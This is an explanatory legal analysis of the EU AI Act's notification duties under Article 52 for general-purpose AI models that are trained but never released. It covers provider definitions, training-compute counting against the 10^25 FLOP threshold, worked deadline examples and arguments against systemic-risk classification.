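# EU AI Act notification duties for general-purpose AI models that are trained but never released

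## What the EU AI Act asks of developers of large general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns finished products, such as software for sorting job applications. Chapter V regulates the large general-purpose models that many of those products run on, and the companies that develop them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that chapter through its AI Office.

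Under Article 52(1) in Chapter V, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model ranking with the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model meets this condition once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks can also start earlier, when "it becomes known" that the model will meet the condition. A company has to reserve computing power in advance for a training run of this size, so it can usually work out the total before training begins, and the notice can fall due before the model exists.

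It is hard to tell who must notify the Commission, because Article 52 places the duty on a "provider", and the Act defines a provider as someone who places the model on the EU market, which happens later, if at all. Training may fail, or the company may shelve the model after safety tests or keep it for its own engineers. What does the company then owe the Commission, and what happens to a notice it has already sent?

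In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission describes the duty in two ways that do not quite match. It tells providers to notify "when developing a model with systemic risk", but further down the same page it refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trains a very large model purely for its own use would have to notify under the first wording but might not under the second.

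### Models, providers and the market

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The model is the trained component, and the system is the product built around it. A chatbot, for instance, is a system with a model inside. Several of the Act's terms apply only to systems, which matters for a model that never becomes a product.

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. The full definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical threshold, which the definition lacks. A model normally qualifies if its training took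 more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on the kind of number that computers use to approximate real numbers. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large body of data takes roughly 10^23 of them.

The test is only indicative. A model trained solely to transcribe speech doesn't meet the definition of a general-purpose model even at 10^24 FLOP, because it performs one narrow task. An unusually versatile model can meet it with less than 10^23 FLOP. For developers who might have to notify, it is rarely unclear whether a model meets the definition, because the threshold in Article 51(2) is a hundred times higher than 10^23 FLOP.

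That article covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in effect the Act's name for frontier models. A model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure before a model is trained, but computation is fairly easy to forecast, so Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities in any general-purpose model whose cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

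The Commission must revise that threshold when advances in technology make it outdated. It would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, normally have three months to object. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review. It was unchanged in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole law dated 30 July 2026.

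Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety and security. This definition alone does not settle whether an unreleased model poses systemic risk. A model that no outsider can use has no reach, but it could still cause harm, for example if someone stole it.

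Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that "develops" a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, "and places it on the market" under its own name, whether or not it charges money. For models in general, this seems to mean that a developer is a provider only if it also places the model on the market. The wording could be read to apply that condition only to those who commission a model from someone else. But the European Commission's plainest example of a provider is an actor that both develops a model and places it on the market, and Article 2(1)(a), which sets the scope of the whole Act, covers only providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union. The market condition also creates the puzzle in Article 52. The company's seat makes no difference, so a developer in California that offers its model in the EU is a provider on the same terms as one in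 Paris.

Placing a model on the market means its "first making available" on the EU market (Article 3(9)). Making it available means supplying it "for distribution or use" there "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free (Article 3(10)). Recital 97 lists the usual routes: software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies, and application programming interfaces, through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

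The Act also applies to AI systems that are "put into service", which includes a provider's own use of a system in the EU (Article 3(11)). The definition does not mention models, but the Commission counts certain internal uses of a model as placing it on the market, so the Act may still apply to a company that keeps a model to itself.

### The duties in Articles 52 to 55

Chapter V sets out what providers owe in four articles.

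- Article 52 requires the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission within two weeks, and lets it argue in the same notice that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk.
- Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.
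- Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it places the model on the market.
- Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk, in addition, to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from Article 54 and from the documentation duties in Article 53. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so most companies that have to notify cannot use it.

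The four articles treat release differently. Under Article 54, the provider must make the appointment before placing the model on the market. The European Commission also ties the documentation and training summary in Article 53 to models that the provider places on the market. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, and in the Commission's view providers must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's lifecycle, beginning with the main training run. But Article 55 applies only to "providers", which raises the same question as Article 52 of whether a developer that has started training and released nothing is a provider. The answer affects far more work under Article 55, because a notice is a short document and a risk assessment for a frontier model is a large project.

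Article 52, titled "Procedure", is in the section of Chapter V headed "Classification rules", while Articles 53 to 55 are in sections whose headings refer to obligations. The European Commission still treats notification as an obligation, although the placement could be read to make it only a step in classifying models. It writes of a provider's "breach of its obligation under Article 52(1)" and holds that such a breach can lead to a fine. The placement does have one practical consequence. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to rely on an official code of practice to show that they comply with those two articles, but Article 52 has no such clause, so signing a code does not discharge the duty to notify.

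### The weight of each text

Only the articles and annexes of the Act create duties. The recitals, the numbered explanatory statements before the articles, are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as the independent guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

The European Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 rank below that and explain how the Commission reads the Act. The Guidelines state that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that thinks the Commission has misread Article 52 can therefore act on its own reading, but it may have to defend that reading in court. Until the Court rules on a point, the Guidelines are the best indication of what the Commission will do.

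The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts drew it up, and the European Commission and the member states have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that declines to sign must show by other means that it meets Articles 53 and 55. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Even for signatories, the Code is weaker than a harmonised European standard. Unlike complying with a standard, following the Code does not create a legal presumption that the provider has met the duties covered.

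This ranking matters for the timing of the notice. Under Article 52(1), which is binding, the notice period starts when it becomes known that the model will meet the condition. Recital 112 says that training takes planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources, so providers can know this before training ends. The Commission's Guidelines go further. Because the planning precedes the main training run, they say providers should estimate the total compute before that run starts and notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The article and the recital therefore support notice during training, but a duty to estimate compute, and perhaps notify, before training begins rests mostly on the Commission's reading of "becomes known". That reading is sensible, but a court could reject it without contradicting the text of the Act.

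The text of the Guidelines dated 18 July 2025 is numbered C(2025) 5045 final, and the later formal version is cited as C(2025) 7719 final. Internal cross-references in the July text are off by one to three paragraphs. For example, it refers readers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", which is explained in paragraph 118. It is safer to check a paragraph number against the formal version before relying on it.

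### Dates, and the effect of the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties in Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

In the year between those two dates, providers already had a duty to notify but faced no penalty for failing to do so. The European Commission expected providers to notify it by 16 August 2025 if they had trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk with a view to placing it on the market after 2 August 2025. The Commission could also take decisions under Article 52 from the start, such as designating a model or rejecting a provider's arguments.

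Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that trained a model in 2024 and never offered it to anyone cannot claim the extra two years, because the model was not on the market before August 2025. The Act has either covered that model since August 2025 or does not cover it yet.

The EU has since amended the Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the most consequential change. The Omnibus itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not change the dates for general-purpose models, Articles 51 to 55, or the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market. The wording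 of the duty to notify is therefore the same as in 2024. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office new powers to inspect AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model, but not models themselves.

The Omnibus replaces only one paragraph of Chapter V, Article 56(6), on codes of practice. It removes the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and publishes the result. Recital 41 explains that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

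The amendment removed the procedure for approving a code, but Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. Recital 41 suggests that providers are meant to be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), which is about representatives, but this is evidently an error for Article 55(2).

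## Working out what counts as one model and how much computation trained it

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to each model separately, so a developer has to work out which versions count as one model before adding up the computation used to train it. This is hard because companies save many versions of a model during development and keep changing it after release.

In its Guidelines, the European Commission identifies a single model by its large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it and fine-tuning may follow. The model's lifecycle begins when the large run starts, and any later changes by the developer or its contractors, before or after release, count as part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers constantly compress, merge and retrain their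 models, which makes finer distinctions difficult.

Suppose a company pre-trains a base model, sells one version as a chatbot, and shelves another version, built to find software flaws, after poor safety test results. The shelved version is part of the model already on the market, rather than a separate unreleased model, and the company's duties for that model extend to it. If the company instead starts a new large pre-training run and shelves the result, it has a second model. It must count that model's computation separately and may have to send a separate notice.

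The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reads the rule strictly and says that further work by the original provider is "never a new model". But a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

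*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, more cautiously advises both providers and outsiders to consider whether a change is significant enough to produce a new model. It reports cases where fine-tuning with little data and computation quickly had a material effect on capabilities. The warning is fair for outsiders, because the test that applies to them measures the computation used and not how much the model changed. For the original provider, Orrick's reading is closer to the text, which has no exception for significant changes. Under this strict rule, the provider doesn't have to treat every version as a new model, but the computation from each round of further training counts toward the same total.

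### Where the boundary is unclear

Continued pre-training is the hardest case. Suppose a company trained a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it on a large new body of data with another 8 × 10^24. Under the main rule, this is further development of the same model. But the second run is bigger than the first and builds general capabilities, so it also fits the Commission's description of a large pre-training run. The total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP on either view, because the count for a model that starts from existing weights (the numbers a model learns in training) includes the computation used to produce them. The choice of view determines whether the company has one model, perhaps already on the market, or a new one that it has not released.

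The problem of working out what counts as one model, and how much computation trained it, may become common. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers could be moving towards persistent training, in which they update a model continuously and no run has a clear start or end.

A developer can also merge two models by combining their weights into a single set. If both came from the same base model, the merged model stays within the base model's lifecycle. If they came from separate pre-training runs, there are two lifecycles, and the Guidelines contain no rule for deciding which one the merged model belongs to.

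In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a "parent". The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop a model, which suggests that the student can be part of the parent's lifecycle. But if the student starts from blank weights and goes through its own large training run, it seems better to treat it as a new model, since that follows the pre-training test. The distinction matters most to a company that keeps the parent in-house and sells the student, because if the two count as one model, the parent is already on the market.

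It is also unclear whether to add up the computation used for different versions of the same base model. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a company fine-tuned five specialised versions of it, using another 10^24 FLOP for each. Each version took 9 × 10^24 FLOP including the base model's training, just under the threshold, but together they took 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission counts computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and fine-tuning one version adds nothing to the others, so it makes more sense to count each version separately, including the base model's computation. However, the Commission's Guidelines also treat all five as one model, which leaves some doubt about counting them separately. If the company merges the five, the total is clearly 1.3 × 10^25.

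### What goes into the total

The annex to the Guidelines describes two measures of training compute. The narrower one counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters, and the European Commission uses it for the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission uses the wider one, cumulative training compute, for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. This measure is based on Recital 111, which refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". As a general rule, providers should count all computation that "contributed or will contribute" to those capabilities, so a forecast has to include fine-tuning planned for after the main training run.

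Because the count covers computation used "prior to deployment", it has no closing date for a model that is never deployed. In any case, the Commission expects a provider whose estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring the model's computation throughout its lifecycle.

The annex gives these examples, which the Commission may change as the technology develops:

| Computation spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
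|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments, if only the lessons carry over | No |
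| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs | No |
| Recomputing intermediate values to save memory | No |

Synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model, can take a lot of computation to produce. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment. A model with 10^12 active parameters that writes 10^13 tokens therefore uses about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, and all of it counts even if the company keeps only a tenth of the text. A failed experiment differs from a discarded sample because none of its output reaches the model.

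The exclusion for public data is harder to justify. The European Commission's reason is that synthetic text on the internet may be indistinguishable from other public text. That makes sense for data a company collected, but a company that generated a dataset itself and then published it knows exactly how much computation that took. The annex's wording apparently still allows the company to leave that computation out.

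The annex does not list reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. The attempts contribute to the model's capabilities, so the computation used to generate them should count under the general rule. It can far exceed the computation used in the rest of training. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but a developer of one could similarly leave out much of the computation by counting only parameter updates.

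Whether an abandoned model's training compute counts toward a later model depends on what the developer reuses. Suppose a company stops a disappointing run at 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If its researchers use only the lessons from that run, the next model's count starts at zero. If they instead start the next model from the abandoned weights and train it for another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, its total is 1.1 × 10^25 and it crosses the threshold. The annex's rule covers "pre-existing model weights" without exception, though it does not specifically mention abandoned models.

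When a student model is distilled from a parent model, the student's total leaves out the parent's training, even if that training took 10^26 FLOP. The total should still include the computation the parent used to generate private training data for the student. The exclusion can't let a provider drop a model's pre-training from the count by distilling the model into itself. Although it applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", the same annex requires providers to include any computation that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters.

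The study by Erben and colleagues is useful on such details, but its rules are not the Commission's. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, released it in a collection of six external studies. The study differs most from the Guidelines on models assembled from several others. When a developer combines existing models into a mixture-of-experts model (one that activates only some of its parameters for each token), the study would by default count only the part that took the most computation. Under the Guidelines, the developer adds up the computation for all the parts. Five models of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 3 × 10^24 FLOP under the study's rule and 1.5 × 10^25 under the Commission's. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could let a company hide computation. They would also spare providers detailed tracking of techniques that together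 use less than 20% of the total, an exemption that the Guidelines lack.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may choose their own method, and the European Commission describes two. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak that the chips achieve.

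Take a cluster of 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds, the result is:

20,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second and crosses the threshold after about 14.5 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take under three days. xAI's Memphis cluster had reached that size by July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues.

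Chip-hours are often easier to find and allow a quick check. In the annex's example, a model trained for 370,000 H100 chip-hours used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 5.6 million chip-hours.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whether the numbers have 8 bits or 32. Chips typically run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a company that trains at 8 bits but mistakenly enters the 16-bit peak for H could report about half the true figure. If the cluster changes size during training, the company calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

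The architecture-based approach counts the operations that the model's design requires. In general, this means multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each full pass. For some large language models based on the transformer, the standard design, the annex gives a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses two operations per parameter in the forward pass, which makes a prediction, and about four in the backward pass, which calculates how to correct it. When Erben and colleagues tested this formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

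The shortcut is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model with 10^12 parameters might use only 5 × 10^10 of them for each token. For 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens, the shortcut gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP with total parameters and 4.5 × 10^24 with active ones. The study recommends counting only active parameters. This also fits the Commission's general formula, since inactive parameters add no operations. The shortcut also leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic data, which a provider has to add separately.

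Now take a dense model with 10^11 parameters and the same 1.5 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training alone leaves this model 10% below the threshold. If the company uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A company that planned the post-training from the start can work this out before pre-training begins, and on the Commission's reading its two-week notification period starts then. A company that decides on the post-training only after seeing the finished base model learns later that it will cross the threshold.

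### The 30% margin in a borderline case

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers should document their assumptions and the uncertainty. If the reported total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value may lie between about 7.4 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. If the estimate is 9 × 10^24, the true value may be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

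Providers compare their best estimate with the threshold. A company whose best estimate is 1.05 × 10^25 should notify, even though the true total may be lower, and one whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 need not do so yet. If a model's true total is between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, its estimate can therefore fall on either side of the threshold without the provider breaking the Commission's rule on accuracy.

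A company that believes its total will be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP cannot use the 30% margin to report 8.1 × 10^24, because the lower figure is not its best judgement. The margin also does not appear in the Act. Article 52(1) also requires notice once the model actually meets the condition, so a company that made a low forecast in good faith must still notify when its own logs show more than 10^25 FLOP.

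The choice of method can matter more than the margin. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the hardware-based and architecture-based figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer that gets 8 × 10^24 FLOP from the architecture could get 1.1 × 10^25 from the hardware, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues propose requiring providers to report both figures and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), here about 9.5 × 10^24. The Guidelines let the provider pick one method. A developer this close to the threshold would be wise to use both and find out why they disagree, since the hardware figure may include compute for evaluations, which it can leave out, and the architecture figure may omit compute for generating synthetic data, which it must count.

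### The review of the threshold

The Commission has been considering a change to the threshold since at least the summer of 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Commission would brief member states that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

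Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold by April 2026. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The Commission's page on these obligations gives no date or proposed figure for the review, and the threshold was unchanged at the end of July 2026. Developers planning a training run should therefore use 10^25 FLOP, but check for a delegated act before relying on it.

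Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and argue that 10^25 catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Both worked examples above, at 4.1 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^25, would fall below the new threshold. The study also sets out an argument for lowering the threshold. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less computation, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. The choice depends on whether the aim is to watch the few largest models or every model with a given level of capability. The Act's definition fits the first aim better, since it compares a model with "the most advanced models" and sets no fixed level of capability.

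The research organisation Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. The list runs only to about mid-2025, so the number today is certainly higher. Like the Commission, Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned variants separately. Many of its figures are rough because it often had to infer the computation from benchmark scores when developers disclosed too little. In tests on models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest entry, xAI's Grok-3, has an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the threshold. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI added it, with a provisional estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

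Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP, which is too wide to plan staffing around. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP might not keep the number small for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and a median of more than 200 by 2030.

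These projections leave out models known only to their developers. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period usually become public. This is plausible for models built to be sold, but less so for models that a company abandons or keeps for its own use, and nobody has published a count of those.

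## Notifying the Commission: the deadline, the contents and the arguments against classification

Once a developer has estimated its model's training computation, it has to work out whether and when it must notify the Commission. The simplest case is a company that intends to release the model in the EU, because it will clearly be a provider. The notice is short. The main difficulties are determining the deadline and what the company can do if it thinks its model is not among the most advanced.

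### What starts the two weeks

Under Article 52(1), the two-week notification period starts when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". For planned training runs, the forecast comes first and starts the period, so the date the model meets the requirement matters mainly to companies whose forecast was too low.

The provider must notify the European Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest. A company that has its figure ready on the first day but holds the notice back until the fourteenth for commercial reasons may therefore already be in breach. The Commission writes on its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, that the provider "has two weeks", but the Act's stricter wording is binding.

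Article 52(1) requires a company to notify the European Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities, and does not mention computation. Read literally, it would also apply to a model that matched the best on the market after only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission does not expect notice below 10^25 FLOP, unless it has itself designated the model. Under its Guidelines, computation is the only trigger until a delegated act adds others, such as benchmark scores.

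Companies that modify someone else's model may also have to notify, and the computation threshold for them may be lower. If a company modifies a model with systemic risk using more than a third of the original training computation, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. For an original that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification using just over 4 × 10^24 FLOP is enough. A modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure should use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as the threshold.

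The Commission's texts differ on how sure a provider must be before it "knows" that its model will cross the threshold. Under the Commission's Guidelines, a provider can be required to notify once it can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross it. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a Commission page written ahead of August 2026, is closer to the Act and tells providers to notify "when they know" what they are developing.

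Suppose a company has reserved chips for 8 × 10^24 FLOP and has an option on more, which it will use if early results are good. Management puts the chance of that at 60%. The company should probably notify now under the Guidelines, but under the Act it does not yet know that the model *will* cross the threshold. A court might well prefer the Act's wording. This argument doesn't help a company that has already committed the chips and budget needed to cross the threshold, because under either test it knows that the model will do so.

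The Act asks for early notice because the information helps the AI Office anticipate which models are coming onto the market and lets providers start working with the office early, according to the full text of *Recital 112* published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The recital says this is especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. If a provider then finds a serious problem, it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded, whereas it could switch off a model on its own servers.

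The European Commission wants the first estimate before the large pre-training run. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold then has to monitor both the computation it has used and the computation it still plans to use. Suppose a company forecasts 8 × 10^24 FLOP but decides halfway through to extend the training, which raises the planned total by 40% to 1.12 × 10^25. The two-week notification period starts when the company makes that decision, even though the model may not cross the threshold for some weeks.

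Since the monitoring continues after release, a company that keeps training a model it already sells could owe its first notice long after launch.

### A dated example

Suppose a company decides on Monday 11 January 2027 to reserve 20,000 chips for 60 days of pre-training and fine-tuning. The total compute will be about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, under the same assumptions as the earlier hardware calculation. The company plans to start training in February and release the model in the EU in September.

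| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | The company commits the chips and knows the planned total. The two weeks start. |
| Monday 25 January | Last lawful day for the notice |
| Monday 22 February | The large pre-training run starts |
| Monday 8 March | The model's actual total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| Monday 22 March | The deadline the company would get if it counted from the crossing |
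| Friday 23 April | Training ends |
| Wednesday 1 September | Planned release in the EU |

On the last lawful day for notice, the model exists only as a plan.

The notification period began in January, when the company learned that the model would exceed 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52(1), the two weeks run from when the requirement is met or from when it becomes known that it will be met, whichever is earlier. A notice on 22 March, two weeks after the company's logs show the model passing the threshold, would therefore be eight weeks late. Counting from the end of training would wrongly put the deadline at 7 May, and counting from release would put it at 15 September.

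A company could argue for a start date in between, because the European Commission ties the notice to the estimate and asks only that providers make the estimate before the large run begins. If the engineers did the calculation on Friday 19 February, the two weeks would end on Friday 5 March, with the run already in its second week. But the Guidelines also take into account what the provider could reasonably foresee. A company that committed in January to using 20,000 chips for 60 days could foresee the total then, and the calculation takes a few minutes.

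The safe course is to count the deadline from the day the company commits the chips. The company can do this routinely by requiring a FLOP estimate with every large internal request for computing power, so that the people who handle the notice hear about the run when management approves it.

Providers that notify late now risk a fine, because the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

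### What the notice contains

Article 52(1) asks for the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. For a model that crosses the computation threshold, the European Commission wants two things in particular:

- the estimated computation in FLOP, to two significant figures
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where precise information was not available

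The company in the example would report 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would explain that it used the hardware-based approach, list the number of chips, the duration and the peak speed, and state that the 40% utilisation is an assumption, perhaps based on its previous run.

When rounded to two significant figures, an estimate of 1.02 × 10^25 appears in the notice as 1.0 × 10^25, which is the threshold itself, although the presumption applies only above it. The provider still has to notify, because its unrounded estimate is above the threshold. It would do well to include the unrounded figure when it describes its method.

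Neither the Act nor the Guidelines calls for a planned release date. A release date would not show how much computation the training will use, so Article 52(1) alone probably could not justify requiring one. The European Commission publishes separate technical guidance on submitting documents, which a provider should check before filing in case it adds fields, such as one for a release date.

Providers must send the notice through EU SEND, which the European Commission uses to keep submissions confidential and confirm who sent them. Confidentiality matters more for this notice than for most filings because the notice can reveal the size of a company's next model before training has begun. In August 2025 the Commission still directed providers to an AI Office mailbox, so older instructions may give the wrong channel.

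A provider's authorised representative in the EU can also submit documents. A non-EU company may not have one yet when it notifies, because Article 54 requires the appointment only before the company places the model on the market. The company can send the notice itself, so the lack of a representative is no reason to delay.

One notice should cover all the versions a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, since they count as one model. The Guidelines do not tell a provider to correct the compute figure in an ordinary notice if training takes more compute than planned. A company whose total rises from 4.1 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP might still choose to tell the AI Office, which encourages informal contact during training.

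### Arguing that the model presents no systemic risk

A provider can use the notice to argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52(2) allows this "exceptionally", and only on the basis of the model's "specific characteristics", so arguing that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is outdated is not enough.

The more promising argument is that the model will not have high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities, so a model without them does not present such risks. The European Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and expects the capabilities of the most advanced models to rise over time. This should help developers well behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, for example, used about 38 times as much computation as a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The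 Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the company in the dated example, at 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would find this argument harder to make.

A company that notifies the European Commission before training a model has no test results for it, so the Commission accepts forecasts of its benchmark scores, for example from scaling analyses. In a scaling analysis, the company trains a series of smaller models in the same way, measures their scores and extends the trend to the planned amount of computation.

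Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to translate and summarise official documents. It first trains five small models with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and tests them on coding, science and general reasoning. From the trend in their scores, it forecasts that the full model will score far below the leading models. This forecast could be wrong because the full model will use 12 times as much computation as the largest one tested, and later fine-tuning could raise its scores beyond the trend.

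This is presumably why the European Commission strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on the model's capabilities. It mentions the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how the provider selected and processed its data, the training techniques, and the kinds of input and output. It also mentions the tools the model will use and how much text it can take in at once. For the translation model, a narrow training dataset and the absence of tools would support the forecast.

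The provider bears the burden of proof. The European Commission's Guidelines ask for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, so an inconclusive forecast will probably fail. Article 52(2) does not use the word "manifestly", and a provider could object that this standard is too strict. But the article does require the provider to "demonstrate" its claim, and under Article 52(3) the Commission must reject insufficiently supported arguments.

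A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms this, but neither it nor the Guidelines give an example of an argument that would succeed. The Guidelines do rule out the argument that a provider's safeguards remove the risk, which many companies would want to make. The Commission explains that a model still presents systemic risk even if safeguards reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The provider can instead count the safeguards towards its risk-reduction duties under Article 55.

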